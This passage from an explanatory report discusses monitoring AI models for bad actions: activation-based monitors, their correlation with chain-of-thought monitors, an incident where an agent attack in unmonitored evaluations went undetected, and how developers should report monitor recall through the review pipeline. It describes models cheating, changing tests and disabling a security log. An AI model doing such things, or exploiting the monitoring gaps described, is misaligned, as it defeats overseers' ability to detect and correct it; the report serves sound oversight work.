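A monitor that reads the model's internal activity could reveal some bad actions that the written reasoning omits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that his team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards tools that can help with safety sooner. This is partly out of concern that more of a model's thinking will happen without appearing in its text. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

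There is some evidence that such tools help people find hidden problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their activation descriptions to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the descriptions, and could succeed even without the data that had misaligned the model.

As a second channel, an internal monitor has an advantage over network logs because it might detect a bad intention that leads to no unusual traffic. But its recall is also unknown, and developers need known bad actions to measure it. It also may not be independent of the CoT monitor. Both may catch a model that deliberates at length about cheating, since this can show in its text and its activations, and both may miss a model that changes a test out of habit. The two monitors would then catch more of the same actions than independent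 monitors would, and the developer would underestimate how many bad actions both had missed.

Internal monitoring also has to be in place before an incident, or the developer has to keep the model available for later study. Henry notes that METR could not query the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI told METR its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published reports show, nobody ever examined the model's internal activity, so the investigators had to rely largely on what the agents had written.

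### What to report with a recall figure

The chance that someone will respond to a bad action depends on more than the monitor's recall on test transcripts. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer, since later filters can discard flagged attacks. The invented figures below show how these losses add up.

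| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all bad actions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the run | 90% | 90% |
| The monitor flags the action | 85% | 77% |
| Automatic filters keep the alert | 80% | 61% |
| A reviewer escalates it | 90% | 55% |

A developer could truthfully report a recall of 85% for this monitor, although staff would respond to only 55% of the bad actions. The Hugging Face attack was missed at the first stage, because OpenAI was then monitoring most of its internal coding agents but none of the evaluations in which the attack took place. GovAI therefore recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends reporting the delay between an attack and its detection, because a correct alarm may come too late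 to prevent harm.

A developer that reports a recall figure should also give enough detail for readers to judge which bad actions it applies to. This includes which model took the actions, what kinds of action they were, and whether they came from staged tests, a model trained to misbehave or real use. The developer should explain how people established that each action was bad and whether they had read the model's reasoning first. It should report the number of cases, the range of uncertainty and the false positive rate alongside the result, with separate figures for the most serious kinds of action.

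For example, a developer might report that a named model tried to disable a security log in 60 staged runs. Staff identified these runs from system records, without reading the reasoning. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless runs of the same task, the monitor caught 51 of the 60, a recall of 85% with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 93%. Reviewers escalated 43 of the 60 within an hour. The developer had no confirmed cases from real use, so it did not estimate recall there.
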